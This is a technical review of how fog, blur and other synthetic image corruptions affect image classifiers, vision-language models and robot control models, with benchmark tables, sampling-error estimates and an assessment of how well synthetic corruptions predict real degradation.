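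Bagel, a model that can both answer questions about images and generate them, scored 66.9% on clean images and 59.6% at the hardest corruption level. Of the 16 corruptions, motion blur gave the lowest score (56.4%), followed by darkness (57.6%) and lens blur (57.8%). Each image receives one randomly chosen corruption per level. If the breakdown uses those same images, each corruption's score comes from about 525 questions, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

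Bagel did no better at the middle level (59.4%) than at the hardest. On three of the six question sets it scored higher at the hardest level, including MMBench, where it scored 59.3% at the middle level and 67.9% at the hardest. Hao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that moderately distorted details mislead the model, while severe distortion makes it rely on the general scene instead.

Among the other models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.4% at the hardest level and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 70.9%. Both are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

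Mammen and colleagues tested five models on questions about driving in October 2026. DrivingVQA draws on French driving theory tests, while NuScenes-QA-mini asks about the objects in view, such as how many there are and what they are doing. The table gives accuracy:

| Model | DrivingVQA: clean | Fog | Motion blur | NuScenes-QA-mini: clean | Fog | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 41.5% |
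| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 52.2% | 50.7% | 35.3% | 37.7% | 36.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 53.6% | 53.3% | 38.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 53.8% | 44.5% | 42.3% | 39.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 45.5% | 44.4% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 44.2% |

Fog and motion blur each lower the five models' average accuracy on DrivingVQA by less than one point. With 1,000 questions, most individual changes are too small to be meaningful. On NuScenes-QA-mini, fog lowers average accuracy by 1.3 points and motion blur by 2.7.

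These small losses don't prove that the models interpret foggy images well, because a model can answer some driving theory questions from general knowledge and earn points on multiple-choice questions by guessing. Running the same questions without images would show how much of the score depends on the images.

The models' confidence also became less informative. Mammen and colleagues measured how well an uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For Gemma4-E4B on NuScenes-QA-mini, this measure fell from 63.5% on clean images to 59.3% in fog and 57.8% under motion blur. A driver-assistance system that relied on such a score to decide when to hand over control would get less reliable warnings in these conditions, when it needs them more.

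### Does fog generally cost less than blur?

The next table gives the share of their score on clean images that models keep under each corruption. CrowdCC is missing because it measures how much an error grows.

| Test and model | Fog | Motion blur | Defocus or lens blur | Zoom blur | Glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, AlexNet | 32% | 38% | 32% | 36% | 31% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 60% | 51% | 51% | 48% | 35% |
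| RoHOI, SAMPL | – | 37% | 27% | 43% | 20% |
| COD10K-C, SINet-v2 | 99% | 75% | – | – | – |
| MMD-Bench (hardest level), Bagel | – | 84% | 86% | – | – |
| DrivingVQA, average of five models | 99% | 99% | – | – | – |
| NuScenes-QA-mini, average of five models | 97% | 94% | – | – | – |

Models score near-perfectly under fog in COD10K-C largely because its fog is thin. The benchmark blends each photograph with plain white at 12% to 44% opacity, which leaves 88% to 56% of the contrast. ImageNet-C's fog leaves 40% to 25% of the contrast in a typical photograph and adds a patchy pattern, and ResNet-50 loses two fifths of its accuracy under it.

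Fog is sometimes more damaging than blur. On the same test images, AlexNet performed worse with fog than with motion blur, while ResNet-50 performed better with fog. Haze did more damage than motion blur on three of the four crowd datasets, and fog caused more errors than glass blur or motion blur in MNIST-C. Since the severity levels of different corruptions have no common scale, a ranking holds only for the settings and models used to produce it.

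The results for glass blur are more consistent. It reduces performance the most among the five corruptions for both ImageNet-C networks and among all 20 corruptions in RoHOI, even though Wen and colleagues changed the glass blur algorithm for RoHOI.

### What might explain the results

Blur removes fine detail, while thin, even fog only weakens it. This fits the results for camouflaged objects, where texture and faint outlines are often the only clues. Sayem's experiments offer some support, since adding a branch that picks out fine detail improved RobustCODLite's Dice score by 2.1 points under motion blur and 1.8 under Gaussian blur, but made little difference under changes in brightness and contrast or under fog.

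Sayem also suggests that batch normalization helps networks ignore changes in brightness and contrast. On ImageNet-C, adding it to VGG-19 lowered the CE by 6 points for fog, 6 for motion blur and 7 for defocus, so there is little reason to think it helps with fog in particular. In normal use, batch normalization applies fixed values from training, so it doesn't adjust to the contrast of each new image.

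Haze probably does so much harm in crowd images because it hides distant heads, which are already small. Hasan and Peng did not test this explanation by comparing the haze with uniform haze of the same average strength. They found that the models most sensitive to haze were also the most sensitive to lens flare, with a rank correlation of 0.94, the highest of all 253 pairs of corruptions. Both reduce contrast, so the loss of contrast probably causes much of the harm.

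No experiment in these studies explains why glass blur is so hard for models. Comparing it with a Gaussian blur of the same total spread, on the same images, would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the grainy texture it adds.

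## Results for robot control models

A robot control model outputs movements that change what the camera records next, whereas a classifier's output doesn't affect the next photograph it receives. If blur makes a cup appear a centimetre too far left, the gripper moves too far left, and the next image may show an arrangement absent from the model's training demonstrations. The next movement can then be further off, but the robot can also recover, because each new image gives the model a chance to correct its last movement.

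The usual score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot finishes the task within a time limit. A robot that narrowly misses a cup it is trying to grasp scores the same as one that never moves towards it, so the success rate doesn't measure how large the errors were or when they began.

### How LIBERO-Plus tests a model

LIBERO has 40 simulated tasks in four suites of ten, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Fei and colleagues made 500 altered versions per suite for each of their seven categories, or 14,000 in all. They ran several models on these, removed tasks that all or most of the models solved, and balanced the rest, which left 10,030 tasks. The 1,601 "sensor noise" tasks consist of 351 from Spatial, 422 from Object, 379 from Goal and 449 from Long.

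*SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the official protocol. Each task gets one trial, with a fixed starting position and a limit of 220 to 520 steps, depending on the suite. In every category except language, the instruction ends with a tag naming the alteration, such as "table 1". Yin and colleagues passed these tags to their model unchanged, so the odd wording may have affected its noise score.

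Fei and colleagues don't specify which cameras they corrupt. According to the RoboVerse documentation, only the main camera's image is corrupted, so the image from a camera on the robot's wrist stays clear. Yin and colleagues describe a new random fog pattern in every frame of a task.

The labels L1 to L5 have two meanings in LIBERO-Plus. In the parameter table, they stand for the strength of a corruption. As difficulty levels, they show how many of four reference models (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved a task, from all four at level 1 to none at level 5. A mildly blurred task can therefore have difficulty level 5 because the movement itself is hard. The reference models' average success falls from 100% at level 1 to 0% at level 5 by definition, so that decline is not evidence that stronger corruption lowers success.

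### The 2025 results

Fei and colleagues published two sets of noise scores, one from the first round of testing and one for the final 1,601 tasks:

| Model | Unaltered LIBERO | Noise, first round | Noise, final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 19.3% | 15.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 75.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 49.9% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
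| π0-fast | 85.5% | 75.8% | 74.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 21.2% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 17.6% | 12.8% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 12.2% | 10.9% |

A high score on unaltered tasks doesn't guarantee a high score under blur and fog. UniVLA and π0 are one point apart on the unaltered tasks but 58 points apart on the final noise tasks. In the failures that Fei and colleagues illustrate, the model typically mislocates the target, so the robot reaches for the wrong place.

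Removing the wrist camera from OpenVLA-OFT lowers its score by 2 points on unaltered tasks and by about 26 on the final noise tasks. Fei and colleagues trained the one-camera version themselves, so small differences in training may contribute, but the 26-point drop is probably mostly due to the missing camera. They also replaced the main camera's image with a black frame. Three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

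When only the main camera's image is corrupted, a two-camera model's noise score partly measures how well the model works from a clean wrist image. This is a fair test for a dirty or badly focused main camera, but real fog would affect both cameras, and a fast-moving arm would blur the wrist camera's image most.

Image corruption does more harm when combined with other changes. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT in 2,000 trials per condition. It succeeded in 71.5% of trials with noise alone, 57.3% with a moved camera alone, and 36.7% with both. If the two caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 41% of trials with both. Success was also lower than the product of the separate rates when the researchers paired noise with a change in lighting, background, object layout or the robot's starting position.

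### Scores near 90% in 2026

By October 2026, some models trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations solved about nine in ten noise tasks. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the control model ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B as its vision-language component. It solved 1,444 of the 1,601 tasks, or 90.2%. *E0.5* (X-Era AI Lab Team, 2026) reports 90.4% for a model built on a network that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, and 89.0% for π0.5, a successor to π0 with about 10,000 hours of earlier training on robot data. For comparison, a model that Fei and colleagues trained on altered tasks, including corrupted images, reached 89.3% in 2025.

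A model described as "trained only on LIBERO" may still have been trained with image augmentation, the use of altered copies of training images. *E0.5* distinguishes between augmented and unaugmented training in its experiments on another benchmark, RoboTwin, so augmentation may also have contributed to its LIBERO-Plus score.

Other recent models still do much worse under noise. StarVLA and X-WAM both succeed in 96.6% of unaltered LIBERO episodes, but their success rates fall to 81.0% and 62.9%, respectively, under noise. FastWAM, which builds on a video model, falls from 97.6% to 39.4%.

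### SimpleMemVLA: one score split into five

Robot papers usually report a single noise score, which hides large differences between corruptions. Yin and colleagues split theirs. Their model, SimpleMemVLA, receives up to 60 past frames from the main camera, covering 30 seconds, along with the current wrist image. It solved 74.2% of the noise tasks:

| Corruption | Low severity | Middle severity | High severity | All severities |
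|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 100% | 95% | 76% | 87.8% |
| Glass blur | 93% | 89% | 79% | 85.7% |
| Gaussian blur (for defocus) | 95% | 78% | 47% | 69.2% |
| Zoom blur | 96% | 77% | 44% | 62.5% |
| Fog | 93% | 80% | 39% | 60.7% |

Fog, zoom blur and Gaussian blur cause most of the loss in success rate, and would account for about 80% of the failures if every corruption had the same number of tasks. At low severity, all five success rates are at least 93%, so almost all of the differences come from the stronger settings.

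Yin and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether a corruption preserves the scene's layout. Motion blur and glass blur smear edges but leave objects roughly in place. Zoom blur shifts objects' apparent positions, strong Gaussian blur erases their outlines, and the changing fog makes the remembered frames inconsistent with one another.

The explanation is plausible. Strong motion blur may also shift the picture, but it moves the gripper and the cup together, while zoom blur changes the distance between them. For fog, running the same tasks with one fixed pattern per episode would show how much of the performance loss comes from the flicker. Flickering fog might be easier for a model without memory, since such a model never compares frames.

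### StableVLA: five models under the ImageNet-C corruptions

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the ImageNet-C corruptions to the original LIBERO tasks at severity levels 3, 4 and 5, using the imagecorruptions package. They ran 500 episodes per condition in each suite. They tested glass blur only on the Spatial suite because it was so slow to compute.

StableVLA, a model by Fu and colleagues, changes the adapter that passes image features from the vision encoder to the language model. It adds a second path alongside the adapter's usual small network. This path measures which feature channels vary together across the image and weakens those that appear unrelated to the rest. Fu and colleagues trained the model with mild cropping and colour changes but without any of the test corruptions.

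The table gives success rates at levels 3, 4 and 5. The rates are averages over the four suites, except those for glass blur. StableVLA is a modified version of VLA-Adapter-Pro.

| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Fog | Glass blur (Spatial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 97% | 87 / 61 / 37% | 74 / 55 / 37% | 71 / 61 / 53% | 92 / 91 / 82% | 91 / 84 / 56% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 96% | 56 / 29 / 13% | 46 / 24 / 11% | 47 / 36 / 29% | 73 / 54 / 38% | 73 / 41 / 8% |
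| OpenVLA | 70% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 6 / 2 / 0% | 62 / 52 / 25% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 67 / 36 / 19% | 71 / 51 / 31% | 74 / 58 / 44% | 91 / 84 / 58% | 84 / 74 / 43% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 82 / 48 / 18% | 52 / 24 / 5% | 82 / 65 / 62% | 95 / 91 / 78% | 60 / 39 / 9% |

StableVLA does better than VLA-Adapter-Pro in every column, and the new adapter is a likely reason because the two models are otherwise similar in design. The comparison with π0.5 is less clear because π0.5 does better under zoom blur at all three levels. Fu and colleagues also list π0.5 at 8.2% for level 3 brightness on the Goal suite, which is probably a typing error, since its values for clean images and for levels 4 and 5 are all 97% or above. If the correct figure is 98.2%, π0.5's level 3 average over all corruptions on that suite rises from 87.2% to 92.2%, close to StableVLA's 93.4%.

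All five models do best under fog at level 5, but fog harms SimpleMemVLA more than any other corruption does. The strongest LIBERO-Plus fog is denser than ImageNet-C's level 5, and SimpleMemVLA also has to reconcile dozens of differently fogged frames. SimpleMemVLA copes better with motion blur, perhaps because its wrist image is clean. Fu and colleagues don't specify which cameras they corrupted in simulation.

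Success rates can depend as much on the task suite as on the corruption. In level 5 fog, VLA-Adapter-Pro succeeds in 93.6% of Spatial episodes and 0.2% of Object episodes. Under level 5 motion blur, StableVLA succeeds in 82.6% of Spatial episodes and 1.0% of Long ones. Longer tasks give errors more time to accumulate, which explains only part of StableVLA's gap. With the same risk of failure per step, a success rate of 82.6% over Spatial's official limit of 220 steps would fall to about 64% over Long's limit of 520.

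### Why some CALVIN scores hardly change

CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, gives the robot chains of five instructions and ends a chain at the first failure. The score is the average number of instructions completed, from 0 to 5. If each instruction succeeds with the same probability $p$, the expected score is

$$
p+p^2+p^3+p^4+p^5 .
$$

A success probability of 94% on each instruction gives a score of 4.17, and 57% gives about 1.25. A moderate loss of reliability on each instruction therefore causes a large drop in the score.

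Fu and colleagues report CALVIN scores for StableVLA, VLA-Adapter-Pro and two experimental variants of StableVLA. The first variant has only the new filtering path. The second keeps both paths but uses softmax, which makes the channels compete for weight instead of setting each one separately. These are the scores at levels 3, 4 and 5:

| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | Fog |
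|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableVLA | 4.17 | 1.23 / 0.46 / 0.24 | 1.56 / 0.64 / 0.34 | 3.48 / 2.86 / 2.10 | 2.84 / 1.97 / 0.88 |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 4.14 | 0.69 / 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.06 / 0.00 | 2.95 / 2.43 / 1.76 | 2.77 / 2.38 / 1.34 |
| Filtering path only | 1.64 | 1.44 / 1.23 / 1.16 | 1.53 / 1.46 / 1.32 | 1.54 / 1.59 / 1.48 | 1.11 / 1.09 / 0.92 |
| Softmax variant | 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.46 | – | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.46 |

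The two complete models lose most of their score under strong motion or defocus blur. VLA-Adapter-Pro does better than StableVLA in fog at levels 4 and 5, an exception to the general pattern.

Only the variants' scores are stable, and they are very low even without corruption. The softmax variant completes on average fewer than one instruction per two chains, and its score stays between 0.44 and 0.48 under every corruption tested. It may succeed mainly on instructions that a fixed movement can fulfil, whatever the image contains. Running it on black images would test this.

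Corruption affects the filtering-only variant, but less than it affects the complete models. Fu and colleagues note that the filtering path can weaken the fine detail needed for precise movements. Blur does less further harm to a model that has already lost this detail. Under level 5 motion blur, the variant completes more instructions than StableVLA (1.16 against 0.24), though it performs far worse on clean images.

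### Sampling error

A success rate from a limited number of trials is an estimate. If the true rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the standard error is

$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .
$$

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. The next table gives this margin for the whole noise category, for one corruption and for one corruption at one of five levels, assuming that the 1,601 tasks are divided about equally:

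| Number of trials | True rate 50% | True rate 75% | True rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,601 | ±2.4 points | ±2.1 points | ±1.5 points |
| 320 | ±5.5 points | ±4.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| 64 | ±12 points | ±11 points | ±7 points |

The margin for a difference between two rates is larger because both contain sampling error. With equal numbers of trials and similar rates, it is about 1.4 times the margin for one rate. For some of the published differences, this gives:

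| Comparison | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) | Exceeds the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT with and without wrist camera | 25.9 | 3.2 | Yes |
| π0 and OpenVLA-OFT | 3.2 | 2.9 | Narrowly |
| E0.5 and ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 0.2 | 2.1 | No |
| E0.5 and π0.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | No |
| SimpleMemVLA, glass blur and Gaussian blur | 16.5 | 6.3 | Yes |
| SimpleMemVLA, Gaussian blur and zoom blur | 6.7 | 7.3 | No |
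| SimpleMemVLA, zoom blur and fog | 1.8 | 7.5 | No |
| SimpleMemVLA at high severity, glass blur and Gaussian blur | 32 | 16 | Yes |
| SimpleMemVLA at high severity, Gaussian blur and fog | 8 | 17 | No |

The last two rows assume 64 tasks per corruption. Yin and colleagues don't give the sizes of their severity groups, but the overall rates for fog and zoom blur imply that roughly half of those tasks are in the high-severity group. Even with 160 tasks per corruption, the margin for the last row would be about 11 points. The data are therefore enough to distinguish the three harmful corruptions from the two milder ones, but not to tell which of the three is worst.

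These margins are approximate because models normally face the same 1,601 tasks. Comparing models task by task would usually detect smaller differences, but papers rarely publish results for each task. The tasks are variants of only 40 originals, so the margins understate the uncertainty about how a model would perform on new kinds of tasks. They also leave out differences between training runs. Most scores come from one trained copy of a model, and a second copy might score a few points higher or lower.

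Repeating a trial can also change its outcome. Ma and colleagues found duplicate records for 101 LIBERO-Plus tasks, and for three of them one record was a success and the other a failure. They caution that one episode per task isn't enough to measure how consistently a model solves it.

Sampling error is much larger in experiments on physical robots. Fu and colleagues applied digital defocus blur to the camera images of a real two-armed robot and ran ten trials per task at each of three severity levels. Averaged over the levels, success fell by 10 to 17 percentage points for StableVLA, 17 to 33 for π0.5 and 27 to 40 for VLA-Adapter, depending on the task. Each clean success rate also comes from ten trials, which gives a margin of error of about 30 points if the true rate is 60%. StableVLA had the smallest drop on all four tasks, which is better evidence that it tolerates defocus blur more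 than the other models do than the difference on any single task.

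## How far synthetic corruptions predict real image degradation

The defocus blur was digital even on the physical robot. To judge whether such a result carries over to a lens that is really out of focus, it helps to ask separately whether the synthetic images look like real ones and whether the models that do best on synthetic images also do best on real ones.

### Looking alike and ranking alike

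Hasan and Peng required the synthetic rain and snow in their crowd-counting benchmark to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of real weather photographs on measures such as brightness and contrast. They point out that this check of appearance doesn't show whether models would rank in the same order in real weather.

The usual way to compare rankings is to run the same models on both kinds of image and calculate the correlation between their scores:

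$$
r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\,\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}
$$

Here $x_i$ is model $i$'s score on synthetic images, $y_i$ is its score on real ones, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the averages over all models. The result is 1 if the points $(x_i, y_i)$ lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if the two scores are unrelated.

Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 on synthetic fog and 80, 75 and 70 on real fog. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1, although every model does better in real fog and the gaps between models are half as large. A high correlation therefore supports using a synthetic test to choose between models, but not to estimate how often a model will fail.

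### Street scenes in real fog and snow

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared synthetic and real corruptions for networks that assign each pixel of a street scene to a category. The study lists 26 combinations of architecture and feature extractor, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023), all trained on the clear street scenes of Cityscapes. The real test images came from ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. For the synthetic test, the team applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes validation images, using only severity level 3 because they considered level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

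The score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. The last column of the table was calculated for this report and is not from the study. It uses the standard formula for the 95% confidence interval of a correlation, $\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh} r\pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}\right)$, with $n=26$.

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
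| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

Snow has the highest correlation, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that synthetic snow looks different from real snow to people. Synthetic frost, which overlays a photograph of frost, predicted the ranking in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

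The fog result is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Narrowing its interval to about ±0.1 would take roughly 300 models. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because many of the models are closely related. Six are different sizes of SegFormer and five are different sizes of InternImage. Still, the intervals for fog and snow don't overlap, so synthetic fog seems to be a poorer substitute for the real thing than synthetic snow.

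One possible reason is that ImageNet-C's fog does not thicken with distance. At level 3, it leaves about 29% of the contrast everywhere, including on the road just in front of the car, and adds a strong pattern of its own. Real fog hides distant buildings but leaves the nearby road fairly clear. Running the same networks on Foggy Cityscapes, whose fog does thicken with distance, would test this explanation.

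Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers don't need to photograph bad conditions. Their own results for fog and night don't support so broad a conclusion. ACDC also has no blur categories, so the four blurs count in the comparison only as part of the average.

### Why the average can agree when fog doesn't

Suppose each model's score is the sum of a general ability, which helps it on every kind of image, and a separate quirk for each condition. Let the quirks be unrelated and have twice the variance of general ability. The correlation between any two single conditions is then 0.33. The correlation between the average of 15 synthetic corruptions and the average of ACDC's four conditions is much higher, because averaging cancels most of the quirks:

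$$
r_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{1+2}=0.33,\qquad
r_{\text{average}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\tfrac{2}{15}\right)\left(1+\tfrac{2}{4}\right)}}=0.77
$$

Both numbers are close to the published 0.349 and 0.759, so the results for fog and for the average are about what we would expect if synthetic fog measured only general ability. The high correlation for snow doesn't fit this model, so synthetic snow may capture something specific to real snow.

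A newer test shows the effect of general ability more directly. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 open-weight video models multiple-choice questions about driving videos, some with synthetic fog and 100 filmed in real fog. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between accuracy in synthetic fog and accuracy in real fog is 0.87. But the correlation between accuracy in real fog and accuracy on everyday videos with synthetic defocus blur is 0.89. Because accuracy on the defocused videos predicts accuracy in real fog just as well, the 0.87 correlation is little evidence that the synthetic fog resembles real fog.

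The models in this test range from 0.8 billion to 125 billion parameters, and their accuracy in synthetic fog ranges from 48% to 77%. Almost any sensible test would rank the strong models above the weak ones across this wide a range. Among the nine models that score between 60% and 67% in synthetic fog, the correlation with accuracy in real fog falls to 0.35. People choosing a model are usually comparing models about this close in accuracy.

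Some pairs of models rank in the opposite order on synthetic and real videos. Gemma 4-31B leads Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 73.1% to 66.1% in synthetic fog but trails it by 82.0% to 87.3% in real fog. The same reversal occurs in rain, in snow and at night. The fog itself may not cause the reversal, since the synthetic and real videos show different scenes and come with different questions, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The real videos also have no clear-weather versions, so nobody can calculate how much accuracy each model lost to the fog.

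### Photographs that are really blurry

The best evidence on blur is older. Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, searched the photo site Flickr for the names of ImageNet categories together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs. They compared ten classifiers, most of them versions of ResNet-50 with different training, on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four blurs. The table gives error rates for six of them:

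| Model | Clean images (200 categories) | Synthetic glass blur | Average of the four synthetic blurs | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 73% | 65% | 58.7% |
| + adversarial training | 25.1% | 71% | 74% | 71.6% |
| + pretraining on more categories | 7.0% | 69% | 59% | 54.8% |
| + AugMix | 7.1% | 65% | 54% | 54.4% |
| + DeepAugment | 7.5% | 60% | 55% | 54.2% |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53% | 45% | 51.7% |

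AugMix and DeepAugment alter training images without using the ImageNet-C corruptions themselves. Across all ten classifiers, the correlation between the last two columns is 0.87. It rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, which performs far worse than the rest.

General ability can't explain all of this agreement. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix is no better than plain ResNet-50 on clean images, yet it has the lowest error on both synthetic and real blur. The blur results are therefore stronger evidence than the correlation for foggy videos, even though they come from fewer models.

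Training with both methods lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points on synthetic blur but by only 7 on real blur. Each error rate measured on 1,000 photographs has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the ranking of models with error rates between 54% and 55% is mostly chance.

Basart and colleagues didn't sort the photographs by type of blur, so the result can't show whether synthetic motion blur or defocus blur better imitates real blur. But the adversarially trained network's results suggest a problem with glass blur. The network does 2 points better than plain ResNet-50 on synthetic glass blur but 13 points worse on the real photographs. It also does worse than ResNet-50 on the other three synthetic blurs.

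The four blur values for ResNet-152 in the published table average 72%, but the table lists their average as 58%. The four values are probably corruption errors relative to AlexNet, because converting them to ordinary error rates gives an average of 58%. The correlations above use the 58% figure.

### Choosing which corruptions to include

Choosing the corruptions more carefully can also improve a benchmark's predictions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) measured how much each pair of 40 corruptions overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training a network on one makes it more robust to the other. They then sorted the corruptions by their patterns of overlap into six categories, including blurs, spatial changes, lighting changes and colour distortions.

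The researchers then generated thousands of random benchmarks and compared the accuracy that 21 models lost on each with the accuracy they lost on five natural test sets:

| Benchmark | Number of corruptions | Average correlation with the natural test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 categories, 3 corruptions from each | 6 | 0.668 |
| 3 categories, 2 from each | 6 | 0.694 |
| 6 categories, 1 from each | 6 | 0.716 |
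| 6 categories, 3 from each | 18 | 0.748 |
| ImageNet-C | 15 | 0.702 |

Six corruptions, each from a different category, predicted the natural results slightly better than ImageNet-C's fifteen. With 12 corruptions covering all six categories, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680 as the numbers per category became more unequal.

By this standard, the LIBERO-Plus selection of four blurs and one fog is too narrow to indicate how a robot will cope with unfamiliar images in general. But the natural test sets consist of unusual or difficult photographs, objects in odd positions, artworks, sketches and a re-collected version of ImageNet, rather than degraded camera images. ImageNet-C predicted performance on the re-collected version better than the balanced benchmarks did (0.857 against 0.785), so whether a balanced benchmark is better depends on what one wants to predict.

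### Corruptions that use depth

Kar and colleagues tried to make the corruptions themselves more realistic. Their set, 3D Common Corruptions, contains 20 corruptions, including z-motion blur, the blur from forward movement described in the section on zoom blur. Four others are depth-aware versions of motion blur, fog, near-focus defocus and far-focus defocus.

The program simulates sideways motion the same way as Z-motion blur, except for the direction of the camera's path. Nearer objects blur more, so a movement that smears a cup 0.3 metres away over 10 pixels smears a wall 1.5 metres away over 2 pixels.

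For defocus, the program cuts the scene into layers by depth and keeps either the near or the far part sharp. It blurs the remaining layers according to their distance from the part in focus, then stacks the layers with soft edges to avoid hard seams. For fog, it applies the standard formula, using each pixel's depth to set its transmission.

Kar and colleagues adjusted the strength of each corruption that has a counterpart in ImageNet-C until its average structural similarity (SSIM) matched the counterpart's at every severity level. A difference in a model's score between the two should then depend more on where the image is degraded than on how much.

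"3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation" checked the realism of its focus blur by using the professional program After Effects to create near and far focus in 200 computer-rendered scenes. One network's errors on these images had a correlation of 0.80 with its errors on images from the paper's own method, and a lower correlation with its errors under ImageNet-C's uniform defocus blur. This supports the realism of the focus effect. However, the correlation was measured across images rather than models, and both sets of images are synthetic, so it doesn't test whether models keep their ranking on real photographs.

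Adding depth to the corruptions changes the ranking of classifiers only a little. Kar and colleagues found similar general trends on the flat and depth-aware versions of ImageNet, with some exceptions. For example, ANT, a noise-based training method, had a better mean corruption error (mCE) than AugMix on the flat corruptions, but the two performed about the same on the depth-aware ones.

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, published accuracy for 13 classifiers under both kinds of blur. These are five of them:

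| Model | Flat motion blur | Depth-aware sideways motion | Depth-aware forward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 70.9% | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| DINOv2 | 67.2% | 69.1% | 66.6% |
| ViT-B | 49.6% | 54.0% | 50.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.4% |
| SynCLR | 37.5% | 54.8% | 50.1% |

The rankings of all 13 models under flat motion blur and depth-aware sideways motion blur have a rank correlation of 0.91. SynCLR, which learned its image features entirely from computer-generated pictures, changes rank the most, from ninth under flat blur to fifth under depth-aware blur.

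Depth may matter more for models that use geometry. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested programs that work out a camera's path from its video. They corrupted one drive from the KITTI driving dataset in 115 ways and compared two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM. DPVO was more accurate in 30 of 43 tests with flat corruptions, but DROID-SLAM was more accurate in all 33 tests with corruptions from Kar and colleagues' set.

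Depth can't fully explain that reversal. The 33 tests include sensor noise and low light, which don't use depth, while the flat corruptions include brightness and JPEG compression, which have no counterpart among the 33. A fairer comparison would pair flat fog with depth-aware fog, but the flat corruptions don't include fog.

The study also includes real drives, for which it used combined corruptions as synthetic counterparts:

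| Real drive | Synthetic counterpart | More accurate on synthetic video | More accurate on the real drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy afternoon | Rain and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 17.96 m | DROID-SLAM, by 16.40 m |
| Cloudy winter morning | Fog and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 2.27 m | DROID-SLAM, by 5.15 m |
| Cloudy evening | Brightness and contrast | DROID-SLAM, by 5.51 m | DPVO, by 10.85 m |

Guessing by coin toss would get at least two of the three predictions right half the time. Each result also comes from a single run, and the real drives differ from the synthetic one in route and camera. Thomas and colleagues describe the winter drive as "fog-like", so even the successful fog prediction wasn't tested on real fog.

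*RobustSpring* (2025) keeps its 20 corruptions consistent over time, between two cameras and with depth. It reports that its robustness results for motion and depth estimation translate to real-world performance. Consistency over time would also suit robot tests, where fog that changes in every frame may itself cause problems.

### Pictures taken with a real camera

Labelled photographs with real blur are scarce, partly because people rarely keep blurry ones. *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020) notes that COCO contains very few blurry images, and that deblurring datasets were too small or lacked object labels. Becker and colleagues note that studies with real cameras vary physical settings such as exposure time but don't share degradation categories or severity levels, which makes their results hard to combine.

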